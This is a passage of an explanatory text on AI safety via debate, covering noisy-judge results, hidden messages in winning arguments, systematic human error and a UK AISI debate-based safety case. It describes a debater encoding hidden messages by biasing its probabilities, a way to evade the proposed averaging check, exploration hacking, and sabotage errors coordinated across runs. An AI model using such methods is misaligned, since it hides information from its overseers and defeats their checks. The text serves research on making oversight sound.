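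The proof uses a single question and 4d possible arguments. The judge rejects every argument if the right answer is no, and is persuaded by exactly one if it is yes. For d = 10 there are 40 arguments, and the two debaters can test two per round, so they settle the question in 20 rounds. If they alternate between answering yes and no until then, they make ten mistakes. But if the judge may wrongly reject the persuasive argument up to five times, they have to test each argument six times, which takes 120 rounds, and they make 60 mistakes. No strategy can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

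So if a judge gives the wrong verdict in 1 percent of rounds, an ordinary learner's error rate can approach 1 percent, while that of debaters with d = 10 may be on the order of 10 percent. The debaters' rate can't get much worse, because some strategy always keeps the expected number of mistakes below about 16kd when k verdicts are wrong. That strategy runs 4k copies of a good learner and proposes the majority's answer. It passes each verdict to one random copy, so the k wrong verdicts can affect at most a quarter of the copies.

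Wrong verdicts can also remove all information about the right answer. In another example from Lechner and colleagues, one in four combinations of arguments leads the judge to the wrong answer. Debaters who argue at random and go with the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. But if the judge also gives the wrong answer in a random third of the rounds, regardless of the arguments, the right answer comes up in only 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of the rounds, and the debaters can do no better than guess.

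These judges are artificial, and Lechner and colleagues do not estimate d for people. But their results show that a judge who is usually right may not be good enough to train on.

### Hidden messages in winning arguments

A debater who is right may have several ways to prove it. For example, the three-clause formula in the section on P and NP has two satisfying assignments. Either one is a valid certificate, so a prover could send a one-bit message by choosing between them.

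Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study this kind of freedom in the protocol for noisy answers, in which Alice reports the probability that the next bit of a program's run is 1 and the judge overlooks small errors. Suppose the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and Alice also wants to hint at whether neglected maintenance caused the damage. She raises every probability by a small amount Δ if neglect was the cause, and lowers every probability by Δ if it was not.

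Holland and colleagues prove two results about K-Lipschitz programs, assuming that Bob checks Alice's reports honestly:

- A small enough bias hardly changes Alice's chance of winning. For K = 1 and a bias below 1/2,400, this chance stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the program itself outputs yes.
- Over T steps, the transcript reveals an amount of information about the hidden fact that grows at least in proportion to Δ^2 T, until it has revealed a fixed share of what there was to learn. This assumes that every step has a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 and that the hidden fact was uncertain enough beforehand.

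The square appears because it takes about 1/Δ^2 tosses to notice that a coin has a bias of Δ. For Δ = 1/2,500, this is about six million steps. (The paper's discussion has ΔT in place of Δ^2 T, but the theorem doesn't support that.)

The second result measures what an ideal observer could learn. To read the message, the observer would have to compare the bits with the probabilities that an unbiased Alice would have reported. A person can't do this for millions of steps, but another program might be able to. So the theorem gives a reason to worry about who else reads the transcripts, but it doesn't show that Alice can sway a human judge this way.

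As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last W steps as well as any single report. For K = 1 and W = 10,000, Alice then wins with probability at most 1/150 if her bias is 1/15,000 or more, while an unbiased Alice with a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5. The judge, however, has to check 10,000 steps instead of one. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they studied, and Alice could get around this check by reversing the direction of her bias at every other step. Her errors would average out to zero, but anyone who knew the pattern could still read the message.

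### When the judge is systematically wrong

Irving and colleagues take the PSPACE theorem to suggest that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do. Whether people are above that threshold is an empirical question. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call *belief bias*. A majority vote among several judges reduces random errors, but not errors that most of the judges share.

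The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has proposed a way to handle shared errors when nobody knows where they are. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and it lets Bob choose a rule that flags up to that fraction as the errors. Whenever the debate puts a flagged question to a person, Bob may replace the person's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, Alice can win only with an argument that would still hold under any set of errors of that size.

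In the drug example from the previous section, 400 of 600 studies favour the drug. If the 600 judgements about these studies are the only questions and ε is 1 percent, Bob can overturn six of them. That still leaves 394 favourable studies, so Alice wins. But if her case were a proof with 100 essential steps, Bob would need to overturn only one. As with the stable arguments of the previous section, the safeguard excludes many sound proofs.

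The proposal also has to specify which questions the fraction refers to. People might be wrong on 1 percent of the questions they normally meet and still be wrong on every question that trained debaters choose to put to them. If we measure ε on ordinary questions, Bob may get too much power, because all the questions relevant to a specialised debate could make up less than 1 percent of the total. In an extreme example from a commenter, the debate is about whether one particular program ever stops, and the judge can consult an oracle that answers such questions for all programs. Bob could overrule every answer that bears on the program in dispute, and Alice could rarely prove anything. We could instead measure ε on the questions that come up in debates, which we can observe, but we would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

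Bob's rule may be far too long to write down. UK AISI therefore suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and restoring it to that state before asking it about each question. The judge can test the copy on sample questions to check that it doesn't flag too many. However, the copy must have worked out its objections before it knows how the debate will go, which could be very hard.

The commenter who gave the oracle example also asked how anyone could find ε without knowing the right answers. The reply gave two methods. One is to have teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of the questions and compare the results. The other is to raise ε until the system stops being useful, and then lower it slightly. The second method sets ε by whether the system is still useful, so it provides no evidence that people's error rate is below ε.

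### A safety case based on debate

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 UK AISI sketched one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The argument has four main claims, and ε now stands for the system's own error rate.

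| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game | A proof that efficient debaters can play such an equilibrium; signs that further training brings little improvement | The system may have avoided exploring better strategies |
| At any such equilibrium, the system is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions | A proof about the debate protocol; trials with human judges | Systematic human error and unstable arguments |
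| The error rate does not rise during use | Continued training on debates about the system's outputs | Some mistakes happen before the next round of training |
| This error rate is too low to cause unacceptable harm | An estimate of how many bad actions serious sabotage would take | The system may coordinate its errors |

Complexity theory contributes mainly to the first two claims. UK AISI regards debaters with unlimited computing power as unrealistic, so the sketch requires only that Bob needs at most polynomially more computing power than Alice. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, whose main theorem was wrong in the 2025 version. A proof can therefore be a weak point in a safety case too, at least until others have checked it.

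Even a correct proof that an equilibrium exists would not show that training finds it. The sketch notes that an algorithm can quickly compute equilibria of games small enough to write out as a table, but calls this weak evidence because debate is not such a game. The sketch also has to rule out *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. For example, a debater might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. One possible test is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, UK AISI would count that as evidence that she was not exploration hacking, but it says nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

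The second claim compares debate with an imaginary process that writes out every argument and counterargument and consults a simulated human about every line. The sketch assumes that this process would nearly always reach the truth. That is true only if people's systematic errors are small and so are the errors of the model that imitates people during training. Researchers could compare human verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but people who judge well there may judge badly where nobody can check the answer. A dishonest debater might also use the same word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who saw only one subclaim would not notice.

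For the fourth claim, suppose the system is wrong in 1 percent of its actions and takes 1,000 actions in each of 100 runs, making about 1,000 errors in total. If the errors are spread evenly, each run contains about ten, which may be too few for serious sabotage. A system that could coordinate across runs might put all 1,000 errors into one run. The developers reset the data centre to prevent this, but according to the sketch, copies of the same system might still coordinate without exchanging messages.

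UK AISI itself judges that the argument is not very strong with current techniques, and it expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts to obtain. The sketch also covers only uses where a few mistakes do little damage, and UK AISI thinks the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not meet that condition.
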